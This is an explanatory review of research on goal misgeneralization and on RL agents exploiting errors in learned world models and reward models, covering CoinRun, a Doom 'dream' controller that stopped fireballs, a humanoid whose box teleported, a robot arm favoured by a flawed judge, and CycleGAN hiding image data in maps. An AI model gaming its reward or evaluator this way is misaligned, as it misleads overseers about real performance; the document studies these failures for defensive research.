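In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when the CoinRun agent should get help from an expert. When this policy saw the game screen, it called the expert 11.4 percent of the time with the coin present and never without it. When it saw only the CoinRun agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with the coin and 13.4 percent without it, apparently responding to ledges instead. So the agent's features probably did not encode the coin.

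One maze network from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, which steers a mouse, was trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five area in the top-right corner. In new mazes, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) predicted the choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing the cheese. They used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. They also found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the cheese. Changing a single number in one of these channels often sent the mouse somewhere else.

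The difference may come from training. The cheese's location varied a little, so it was somewhat useful to the network, whereas the coin was always at the end of the level.

### Which resemblance counts?

An agent can pursue something it has never seen if that thing shares a feature with its training goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

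*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) traces agents' apparent preference for colour over shape to a more arbitrary cause. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified maze. Screens make yellow from red and green light, so an agent can detect the line through either colour channel. Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. Some became less capable when the line was blue. The training runs differed only in their random seed, so the same change to the environment can make one agent pursue the wrong goal and another less capable.

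Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether such preferences follow a pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape, then trained most of them on a second one. They tested the agents on every pairing of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. They scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in almost 90 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. If that holds more widely, further training in a better simulator may not remove a preference that an agent acquired from an artifact.

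Language models can misgeneralize in a similar way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by position.

### Why exploits fail visibly and cues may not

Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goals to its understanding of what earns reward. An agent that relies on a physics exploit loses capability when the exploit stops working. If the robotic fish's fast flutter produces no thrust in real water, the fish barely moves and its owner notices at once. If its policy has learned no other stroke, the fish also can't swim toward a wrong goal.

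A cue often affects only where an agent tries to go. Moving the coin did not change how high the CoinRun agent could jump or how the enemies behaved, so its skills still worked. Someone who did not know the coin was the goal would think the agent was playing well.

Whether the loss of an artifact is obvious depends less on whether it is a cue or an exploit than on whether the agent needs it to move or only to decide where to go. The opponent's paddle in Pong is a cue, but agents use it to control every movement, so its loss is obvious. Wall sliding is an exploit, but an agent that depends on it can drive normally until it hits an obstacle.

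### From an artifact to an unintended goal

CoinRun's physics and graphics had no fault that mattered. The concern about generated training worlds is that a general agent, trained in a great many of them, could acquire an unintended goal from the generator's mistakes. The argument needs four premises:

1. The artifact predicts reward across many generated worlds.
2. The policy represents the artifact as something to seek.
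3. The agent's abilities survive the move to the target setting.
4. The target setting contains something that triggers the pursuit.

In Song and colleagues' work on background images, features specific to one level lost influence as the number of levels grew. Generated worlds may likewise vary too much for any artifact to predict reward in most of them. But worlds from one generator may share its errors, and some artifacts, such as episode length, are the same everywhere by design. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it. Monsters were nearly always around, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Episodes in learned world models are also often short, and an agent trained only in those might form similar preferences.

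One objection to the second premise is that a policy can respond to an artifact without seeking it. The arm that closed on air, for example, was probably repeating a movement. However, Mini and colleagues' cheese channels show that a trained network can represent a target and steer by it, and Brown and Young's agents had coherent preferences among objects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) counts implicit representations as goals if they play the same role as an explicit one. These findings and this definition make the premise plausible for objects and places. The evidence is much weaker for a faint visual flaw, which an agent could use as a signal without heading toward it.

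An agent trained on faulty physics may also be too clumsy in the real world to pursue any goal. The reply is that better generators will weaken this protection. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. A more accurate model makes the agent more competent, including at pursuing the wrong goal if its learned reward is biased. Varied training worlds also build robust skills, which Langosco and colleagues consider a precondition for goal misgeneralization. However, CoinRun is weak evidence for the third premise. Its test levels had the same physics and graphics as the training levels, so it didn't test whether the agents' skills carry over to a different world.

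The last premise seems to conflict with the definition of an artifact as something with no counterpart in the target setting. An agent that seeks an artifact may find nothing to pursue there, but the yellow gem example shows that an agent can also pursue something that only resembles what it learned to seek. An agent that learned to seek a shimmer might head for wet floors or glass. Engineers would struggle to rule this out because they would have to know what the network treats as similar, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest can depend on the random seed.

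### Has a generated world ever caused it?

No published case appears to show goal misgeneralization caused by an artifact of a learned generator. In CoinRun and the mazes, researchers created the misleading correlation on purpose. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples this way, so these reveal little about how likely the problem is in practice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention training agents in generative environment models and world models, but their experiments use hand-built grids. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to illustrate the problem.

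Shah and colleagues do describe one unintended case. In a simulated three-dimensional world, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner bot sometimes showed it the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its own negative rewards, and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. The always-correct partner was an artifact of how people built the training world, but they included it deliberately as a teaching aid, so it was not a generator's error.

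*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the misleading correlation arose by accident. Three robot policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings from many sources. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated test, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different part of the collection. Xing and colleagues attribute this to visual differences between the parts, such as camera angle, but did not identify the exact cue. The policies learned by imitating recordings, so the case involves neither a generator nor a reward.

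To demonstrate the effect for a generator, researchers would need to train one agent with an artifact that the generator produced by accident and another agent without it. In the target setting, the first agent would have to competently pursue something that the second ignores.

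## What do agents exploit in learned world models?

In learned world models, agents mostly exploit predictions of success in situations that the training recordings barely cover. For example, a model might predict that a box will jump into a robot's hand or that a monster will never fire. Some agents trained in such models have still worked in real games and on real robots. Their developers typically either corrected the model first or kept the agent close to recorded behaviour.

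### How training inside a model works

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, in three phases. They started with 2,541 hours of recorded play, which included the players' keyboard and mouse actions and a log of events such as obtaining an item.

1. A network learns to predict the next video frame, in compressed form, from earlier frames and actions.
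2. The same network learns to predict what a human player would do next in a given task and how much reward would follow.
3. Reinforcement learning improves the policy. The model starts from a stretch of recorded play, the policy picks an action, the model predicts the next frame, and the reward output scores it. The cycle then repeats from the predicted frame.

The agent does not touch Minecraft itself until the final test. In the third phase, it maximizes an imagined return,

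$$\hat J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\hat r(\hat s_t)\Big],\qquad \hat s_{t+1}\sim\hat p(\,\cdot\mid \hat s_{\le t},a_t)$$

where the hats mark quantities that come from a network. An error in the predicted states $\hat s$ or in the predicted reward $\hat r$ can therefore raise the return. Some systems calculate the reward with ordinary code instead, but the code still has to work from predicted states.

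### Why the policy ends up where the data are thin

A world model learns by reducing its average error on the recordings. Suppose one kind of situation, such as a robot's open hand close to a box, fills a share ε of them. The average error is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,e_{\text{common}}+\varepsilon\,e_{\text{rare}}$$

If the open hand appears for one minute in a 16-hour recording, ε is about 0.001. Even very bad predictions of what happens next barely affect the average error, so training does little to correct them. But the policy can visit situations in any proportion, so if the model wrongly predicts reward around an open hand, the policy can learn to spend most of each episode there. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

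Robot recordings are often biased toward success because many show people demonstrating a task correctly. A network trained on them could learn that objects rise when the hand rises, but not that the fingers must close first. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that false success was the most common error in models trained on data collected by people. They also trained a model on robot play, in which a robot attempts a stream of varied instructions without supervision and often fails. With six hours of either kind of data, errors on successful attempts were similar (0.084 for demonstrations and 0.082 for play, on a scale of visual difference). On missed grasps, the error was 0.080 for demonstrations and 0.066 for play.

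The bias also appears in models that other groups have released. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *World Models Dream of Success* and found that they responded weakly to changes in the robot's actions and predicted success-like outcomes for attempts that had failed. After further training on successful demonstrations alone, 90 percent of the predictions for failed attempts still looked like successes.

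This kind of error flatters bad policies most. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success rates with the true rates in a hand-built simulator. For the baseline world models, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{predicted rate}=0.919\times\text{true rate}+0.087$$

By this formula, a policy that never succeeds appears to succeed 8.7 percent of the time, but the formula is almost exactly right for a policy that always succeeds.

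Training only on successes does not always have this effect. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. The model may have learned about failure before fine-tuning.

### The Doom experiment

The best-known exploit of a learned world model comes from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. The agent earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

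Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of an agent acting at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die, given the current numbers, the agent's action and the network's hidden state, which is a running memory of the episode. An evolutionary algorithm then adjusted the policy, a controller with only 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in the predicted game, which Ha and Schmidhuber call the dream.

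In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber point to two causes. First, the model had learned from random play, so a controller searching for high scores could reach situations where the model's predictions were wrong. Second, the controller received the model's hidden state as an input, like a player who can read the game engine's memory as well as the screen. Because the hidden state helps determine what happens next in the dream, the controller could learn which movements pushed that state toward a future without fireballs.

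Their remedy was to make the dream more random. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next states, and the program draws one of them. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the odds. In the method they used, which comes from earlier work on generating drawings, the probability $p_k$ of each possibility becomes

$$p_k(\tau)=\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose a monster has a 5 percent chance of starting to fire. At a temperature of 1 the chance stays at 5 percent, and at 1.15 it rises to about 7 percent. At 0.5 it falls to 0.3 percent, and at 0.1 it is practically zero. (The temperature also changes the amount of random variation within each possibility.)

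Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then ran it for 100 episodes of the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

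At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers had almost perfect scores in the dream and did no better than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the monsters in the dream never fired whatever the controller did, so it did not cause the high scores and did not need to dodge to get them. The same may be partly true at 0.50.

At higher temperatures, a trick that depends on a precise response from the model becomes unreliable, while dodging still works. The best controller was trained at a temperature of 1.15 and scored higher in the real game than in the model's dream. At 1.30, the dream was so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results were more consistent.

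The table supports adding randomness, but it doesn't show how to choose the right amount without access to the target setting. The dream score falls steadily as the temperature rises, so finding that 1.15 was best required testing in the real game. Such a test is much easier to run in Doom than on a robot. The ± figures describe variation between episodes, not between training runs, so the best temperature might differ if someone repeated the experiment.

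### A humanoid that moved a box without touching it

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, ran into the same problem with a far larger model and a physical robot. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Their 1.4-billion-parameter world model predicts the robot's camera view ten times a second from the commands sent to the robot's body. They first trained it on 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot. People labelled the frames that showed the task under way, and the model's reward output was trained to recognize such frames.

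Each imagined attempt started from 32 recorded frames and ran for 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds, without another real image. The policy learned from scratch, with no demonstrations and no penalty for unusual behaviour.

The agent soon found ways to get the box without grasping it. In one imagined attempt, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box toward it with what Amigo and colleagues call an "invisible force."

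To correct the model, they ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and recorded the results. They then trained the model further on the play data and all the new recordings, and replaced its reward output with a new one. Each exploit revealed an error in the model and showed them where they needed more data. They repeated the process seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data per round. These recordings totaled 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final 20.9 hours of data. People also wore headsets and acted inside the model to look for situations it predicted badly.

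In the corrected model, the box no longer teleported or slid toward the hand in the examples they show. Amigo and colleagues then tested policies on the real humanoid and on two other robots, each with its own world model. One robot arm pushed a T-shaped block into position, and a four-legged robot pushed a cube into a soccer goal. These are the successes in ten attempts:

| Training method | T-shaped block | Cube into goal | Humanoid lifts box |
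|---|---|---|---|
| Their method | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| PPO in the same world model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Imitating demonstrations | – | 6* | 7 |
| Their method with a smaller world model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*The cube only had to come close to the goal. It never fully entered.

Eight successes out of ten show that a policy trained entirely in a corrected model can work on a real humanoid. The table compares training methods, not earlier and later versions of the model, so it does not measure how much the seven rounds helped. Imitation succeeded on the humanoid seven times out of ten without any training in a world model, and ten attempts are too few to show a real difference between the two methods.

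The last row is better evidence that the model's accuracy matters. The smaller model normally only helps calculate the policy updates. When Amigo and colleagues also used it to generate the imagined attempts, the resulting policies failed every time. The smaller model was also overconfident. When it predicted the same humanoid sequence several times, the differences between its predictions were only 28 percent as large as its error, compared with 67 percent for the large model. The policies may have exploited its errors or had nothing useful to learn from.

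Correcting a model this way means running half-trained policies on real hardware, which training in a model is partly meant to avoid. A policy's own failures may also not be the most useful data. To repair a robot world model, Xu and colleagues compared training on failures from the current policy with training on an equal number of counterfactual failures, which show what different actions would have led to. The gap between the values of successes and failures was 0.124 after training on counterfactual failures and 0.014 after training on the policy's own. However, their policy was not searching for errors in the model, so its failures may have been less informative than those of the humanoid.

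### Wrong predictions and wrong scores

A high imagined return can come from a false prediction or from a reward model that scores an accurate prediction too highly. Repeating the same actions on the real robot and scoring the recording with the same reward model can distinguish the two. The prediction was probably wrong if the score drops, and the reward model is wrong if the score stays high even though the task fails. The humanoid's exploits were clearly prediction errors, because the images showed a box moving in an impossible way.

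Yin and colleagues describe more errors of this kind. They trained policies on five to ten demonstrations, then improved them by reinforcement learning inside a video model. The reward at each step was the increase in estimated progress on the task. In several runs with models trained on data collected by people, the policy learned actions that made no sense in reality but earned a high predicted reward.

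Many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policies learned useful skills alongside the exploit, and that some of what they learned applied only to situations that never arise in reality. For example, a policy might learn what to do after a carrot jumps into its gripper, and never need that knowledge. The Doom agent did poorly in the real game because its exploit replaced dodging, the one skill the game requires.

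With longer training, the policy's imagined return kept rising while its real success rate fell. Small errors in predicted depth or contact shift the boundary between success and failure, and the policy gradually adapted to the false boundary. The decline in real success was largest when the policy kept returning to a few high-reward situations. Yin and colleagues recommend stopping training early, based on real trials.

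*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) isolated errors in the reward. The robot arm trained in MuJoCo, so no learned model predicted the physics, but a learned model called Robometer scored each attempt from eight images and the written instruction. The task was to open the middle of several drawers. Before reinforcement learning, the policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts and the upper drawer instead in 14.1 percent.

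Training on Robometer's scores raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. When Luo and colleagues instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. Someone watching only the success rate would have thought training on Robometer was going well.

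Robometer did not prefer the wrong drawer. It simply scored opening any drawer far above doing almost nothing, which was the most common failure. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the best policy produces each attempt ξ with probability

$$\pi^*(\xi)\;\propto\;\pi_0(\xi)\,e^{R(\xi)/\beta}$$

where *R* is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose successes score 0.8, wrong-drawer failures 0.7 and other failures 0.1, with β at 0.5. From the starting rates above, success rises to 38 percent, and wrong-drawer failures rise too, from 14 to 25 percent. Both gain at the expense of the other failures, which fall from 69 to 37 percent.

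A standard accuracy test can hide the flaw for the same reason. Robometer scored a success above a randomly chosen failure about 85 percent of the time, because most failures were easy to recognize. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance.

The behavior carried over to a real robot arm. With 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3 percent of trials before reinforcement learning, 24.2 percent after training on Robometer's scores and 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's record.

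Large general-purpose models also make such mistakes as judges. According to *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it. It gave only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. Yin and colleagues used vision-language models to provide rewards and found that false scores often destabilized training.

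In a video world model, the two kinds of error can combine, because a false image can mislead an otherwise accurate reward model. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to reduce this problem.

Some high scores come from a fault in the reward rather than from either error, as with the boat in CoastRunners. In the cube task, Amigo and colleagues gave 1 point for frames that resembled a demonstration and 10 for frames with the cube at the goal. When they trained PPO with short episodes, its policy repeatedly approached the cube and backed away to collect single points.

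### What developers report about transfer

According to Yin and colleagues, most robotics groups until recently used video models to produce extra examples for imitation. Reinforcement learning directly inside the model is harder, because small prediction errors can distort the policy updates. Several groups have now succeeded at it, often by using measures that keep the policy near familiar behaviour.

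Dreamer 4 has several such measures. Hafner and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the policy that imitates human players and penalize the trained policy for departing from it. They also oversample successful play when they train the policy and the reward output, but not when they train the model to predict frames, because that could make its predictions too optimistic. The policy update uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a wildly inflated reward prediction counts no more than a slightly inflated one.

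The agent played 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning only from recordings. Training inside the model also made the agent faster and more successful than imitation alone did, with the largest gains on the hardest steps. Any errors the agent met in the model did not cancel out what it learned there.

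When a person played inside Dreamer 4's world model, 14 of 16 tasks worked, compared with 5 in the large version of an earlier model, Oasis. After a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, large structures that nobody had built would appear. An agent rewarded for building could presumably exploit that. Dreamer 4's model avoids this fault, but it uses only the last 9.6 seconds as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

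Yin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning in the model trained on robot play improved success rates on real robots by up to 65 percent, with 20 trials for each version of a policy. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) reports a smaller gain on a block-pushing task, with an average success rate of 17.3 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for imitation. Adding 8,000 failed attempts to the model's training data raised the average to 18.5 percent, but this increase was smaller than the variation in the results. The policy improved consistently when it could make only moderate changes to the imitated actions. It did worse than imitation alone when the limit was loose, which is consistent with larger changes taking it into situations that the model predicts badly.

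The humanoid's policy had no such limit but succeeded after seven rounds of correction, which suggests that a limit is not essential if the developers can keep fixing the model. But the groups behind these results chose which systems to develop and publish, so the results are evidence that transfer is possible but can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

Google DeepMind has gone furthest toward training agents in many kinds of generated worlds. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on the company's Gemini model that first learned to act in video games, then practised in interactive, photorealistic scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. One Gemini model proposed tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and another scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The agent trained on its own scored attempts.

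After practice in urban scenes, the agent improved on nearly all its training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not trained. *SIMA 2* calls this a preliminary example, and most of the tasks involved navigating to something.

The scoring method has had some testing outside generated worlds. In ASKA, a commercial video game, an agent that practised with Gemini's scores progressed much further than before and built a shelter within an hour. The Genie 3 result was tested less rigorously because the practice and test scenes came from the same generator, so an agent that had learned to rely on an artifact common to both would have kept its advantage in the test.

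## Are the artifacts of learned generators subtler and less stable?

Some artifacts of learned generators are subtler and less stable than those of other simulators, but neither property holds in general. Generated images and videos contain statistical traces that neural networks detect and people miss, but also flaws that anyone can see, such as a street that has changed by the time the camera turns back. Many flaws vary with the camera's path, the length of the rollout and the version of the model, but one of the subtlest traces is also among the most stable. No published study appears to have directly compared the artifacts of learned generators with those of other simulators.

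### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of image, produced a striking example of a subtle artifact. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map, and a second network, *G*, turns the map back into a photograph. Training pushes the maps to look like real maps and also penalizes the difference between the original photograph and the reconstruction:

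$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$$

The photographs reconstructed from maps were nearly perfect, even though a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. One reconstruction reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof exactly, although the map showed that area as plain grey.

*F* had encoded the missing details as faint, fine-grained variations in the map, which Chu and colleagues made visible by boosting the local contrast. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost completely, as did saving the map as a JPEG. Smoother noise did little harm, which indicates that most of the hidden information was in the finest detail.

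The code also depended on context. When the researchers painted a tree onto a field, the map changed far beyond the tree. Adding the same change to the map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree.

CycleGAN trained the two networks together, so *G* got better at decoding whatever *F* encoded. A world model usually isn't trained to leave signals for the policy. CycleGAN therefore shows that a generator can produce a signal people can't see and that another network can learn to read it, but it doesn't show that world models' frames contain hidden reward cues.

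### Fingerprints in generated video

Most video generators first produce a compressed version of a video and then expand it into frames, typically four at a time. In *VAE Rhythm*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a frame's quality depends slightly on its position in its group. They measured this by repeatedly compressing and reconstructing a clip, starting from the first frame, then the second, and so on, with a freely available network that also works in groups of four. The reconstruction error is lowest when the network's groups line up with the generator's, so it dips at every fourth starting point. Real video lacks this pattern because a camera records each frame separately.

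Sun and colleagues tested 39 variants of 31 generators. Of the 36 variants they could compare with matching real clips, 30 had a significantly stronger rhythm than the real clips. Passing real clips through the compression network also created the rhythm, but re-encoding them in an ordinary video format did not, so the expansion step is the likely cause.

People often mistake generated video for real video. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of clips of people speaking in public, human viewers correctly identified 52.6 percent of the generated videos and 76.0 percent of the real ones. They called generated videos fake about twice as often as real ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. A detector that used only the rhythm, with no training on examples, ranked a generated clip from the collection as more suspicious than a real one 76.2 percent of the time.

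Other traces are specific to one model. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) reports that the noise in generated videos has a different spectrum from the noise in generated images, and that each video model adds its own patterns. In *Seeing What Matters*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025) distinguish low-level traces of a generator's architecture from visible content flaws particular to one model, and argue that detectors should look for the low-level traces. According to Sun and colleagues, such traces are also likely to last, because developers correct flaws that viewers notice but have no reason to remove traces that nobody sees.

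### Why a fingerprint is not yet a reward cue

Detectors learn from examples labelled as real or generated, but an agent that trains inside a generator sees only generated frames. A fingerprint that is the same in every frame doesn't indicate which action earns reward. The four-frame rhythm does vary, but it would rarely help an agent, for the same reason that the key-frame pattern in compressed video rarely would.

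A fingerprint could become a cue if engineers trained a reward model on real recordings of successes and generated recordings of failures. The reward model could then score an attempt by whether it looked generated. A policy trained on those scores would be rewarded for anything that made the images look more like camera footage, whether or not it helped with the task.

Many faint traces would also disappear before they reached the agent. When Sun and colleagues put real clips through the compression network and then measured them at about half the resolution, the median strength of the rhythm fell from 0.64 to 0.33. Agents often receive images shrunk much further than that. However, some policies don't receive images. The Doom controller's inputs were the world model's compressed numbers and hidden state, where a signal can be strong without ever appearing on a screen. People therefore can't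 reliably judge which artifacts a policy can use by looking at the images.

### Flaws anyone can see

*WorldMark* (2026) distinguishes three visible failures of interactive video worlds. Frames can flicker, the geometry of a scene can drift until it becomes inconsistent, and a model can replace a street while the camera faces away. Current models do very well on consistency between neighbouring frames but less well on geometry over long stretches.

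*MemoBench* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on objects that change while out of sight. In each of its 360 reference clips, an object undergoes some process, such as powder pouring from a container, and the camera turns away and comes back while the process continues. Each model received the first frame and a description, plus the camera's path if it accepted one. None could reliably show the object in its updated state when the camera returned.

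A model can also avoid memory errors by generating few events. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interactive models. HY-WorldPlay was the best on all seven measures of keeping people, objects and scenes unchanged, but it started only 31.7 percent of the events it was supposed to show. An agent trained in such a world might never learn that events like a door closing behind it can happen.

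Agents are probably more likely to exploit these flaws than fingerprints, because an agent can cause the flaws. The box that teleported into the humanoid's hand was easy to see. An agent with the task of finding an object could learn to turn away and back until the model generated one, much as the NetHack agent waited for a hallucination that resembled the Oracle. So the claim that learned generators have subtler artifacts fits many fingerprints, but not the best-documented exploit of a learned world model on a robot task.

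### What changes an artifact within one model

The memory tests also show that the flaws are unstable. In one *WorldMemBench* test, the camera turned away from a scene and back three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between an object's original appearance and its appearance on return fell by an average of 0.229 between the first return and the third. Part of the decline occurred because the camera gradually drifted from its original direction. But even in 431 cases where the camera left and returned properly, the similarity of the whole scene fell by 0.152.

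Memory depends on the camera's route as well as the number of returns. In two other tests, the camera first turned left and back, then either repeated that movement or turned up and back down. On average, all seven measures of memory fell further on the second return when the camera changed direction.

Engineers can also alter the flaws without retraining the model. For LingBot-World v2, Zhou and colleagues compared giving the network its whole history with giving it only recent frames. Object appearance scored 0.564 with the whole history and 0.426 with only recent frames. Adding earlier frames from similar viewpoints to the recent ones scored 0.531 on appearance but showed the outcome of events best. An engineer who shortens the history to save computing time may therefore change the artifacts the agent encounters.

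Errors in the model's own earlier output add to the problem. *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in two ways. In the first test, every model received the same true recording and generated only the return to a scene. In the second, which added two more models, each model generated the whole journey. Matrix-Game 3.5 had the best geometry in the first test when the camera returned to a new viewpoint, but it was second-worst of the eight models in the second test.

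Policy training resembles the second test, because each prediction builds on earlier ones and on the actions the policy chose. Two policies can therefore meet different artifacts in the same model. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent practised in Genie 3, one of the added models. Genie 3 had the highest scores in the full test, but its geometry score fell from 0.82 for views it had already shown to 0.52 for new viewpoints. When it returned to an earlier scene, the scene was sometimes noticeably different.

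There is less evidence about the random seed. The Doom agent's trick worked in only some episodes, and added randomness weakened it. Seeds also matter when a generator builds objects. *EmbodiedGen V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates three-dimensional objects and scenes for physics engines. Its check for complete, undamaged shapes passed 75.9 percent of single attempts. The system retries failed shapes with a different seed, and with all its checks it needed an average of 1.35 attempts per usable object.

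### From one generator to the next

An upgrade can remove some artifacts and introduce others. *WorldMemBench* includes two pairs of successive models, scored here from 0 to 1, with higher scores better:

| What the model had to preserve | Matrix-Game 3 | Matrix-Game 3.5 | LingBot-World | LingBot-World v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's face | 0.483 | 0.019 | 0.393 | 0.534 |
| An object's appearance | 0.612 | 0.471 | 0.448 | 0.564 |
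| The order of near and far surfaces | 0.611 | 0.645 | 0.680 | 0.517 |
| The course of an event out of view | 0.046 | 0.240 | 0.808 | 0.696 |

Matrix-Game became worse at faces and better at events, and LingBot-World did the reverse. (A return on which no face is visible counts as zero, so poor camera control can lower that score too.)

Detectors of generated video provide a broader test, because a detector that relies on an artifact fails when a new generator lacks it. *D3* (2025) proposed that generators could not reproduce the second-order features of real video, roughly how the change from frame to frame itself changes. Its detector needed no training and performed well on the generators of the time. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested the same detector on newer generators, where it scored 53.8 percent on open models and 35.1 percent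 on closed ones. Guessing would score 50 percent, so on the closed models the supposed sign of a generated video had become more typical of real ones. Seven detectors averaged between 43.9 and 57.3 percent on every generator, and the best detector varied by generator.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, looked for the reason inside a detector. They trained a simple classifier on the detector's internal features, using only five videos from each of ten generators. It identified the right generator 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. They then trained a detector to rely less on such features. The classifier's accuracy fell to 43.4 percent, and the new detector caught about 10 percentage points more of the videos from unfamiliar generators. But simply disrupting the features most closely tied to a generator's identity made detection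 worse. Evidence specific to one generator evidently overlaps with evidence that applies to many.

The four-frame rhythm persists across generators because many of them share the design that causes it. Its period varies, though, from four frames to about five in one model and eight in others, and two older generators, Gen-2 and Pika, lack the rhythm. An artifact's stability seems to depend on its origin. One that comes from a common architecture can outlast several generations of models, while one that comes from a particular network's learned parameters may disappear when that network is retrained.

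If developers freeze a learned generator during training, the agent can learn its artifacts as it could any other simulator's, even if those artifacts change between versions. A new version can later break the agent's behaviour or make an earlier correction useless.

### Reading, reproducing and switching off a fault

Engineers can often trace a fault in a hand-built simulator to a particular rule. Kadian and colleagues could change Habitat's sliding rule with one setting and rerun the same nine navigation models. A learned world model has no such rule to read or change. Correcting the humanoid's world model took seven rounds of new recordings and further training. Each round can also alter predictions that were already right.

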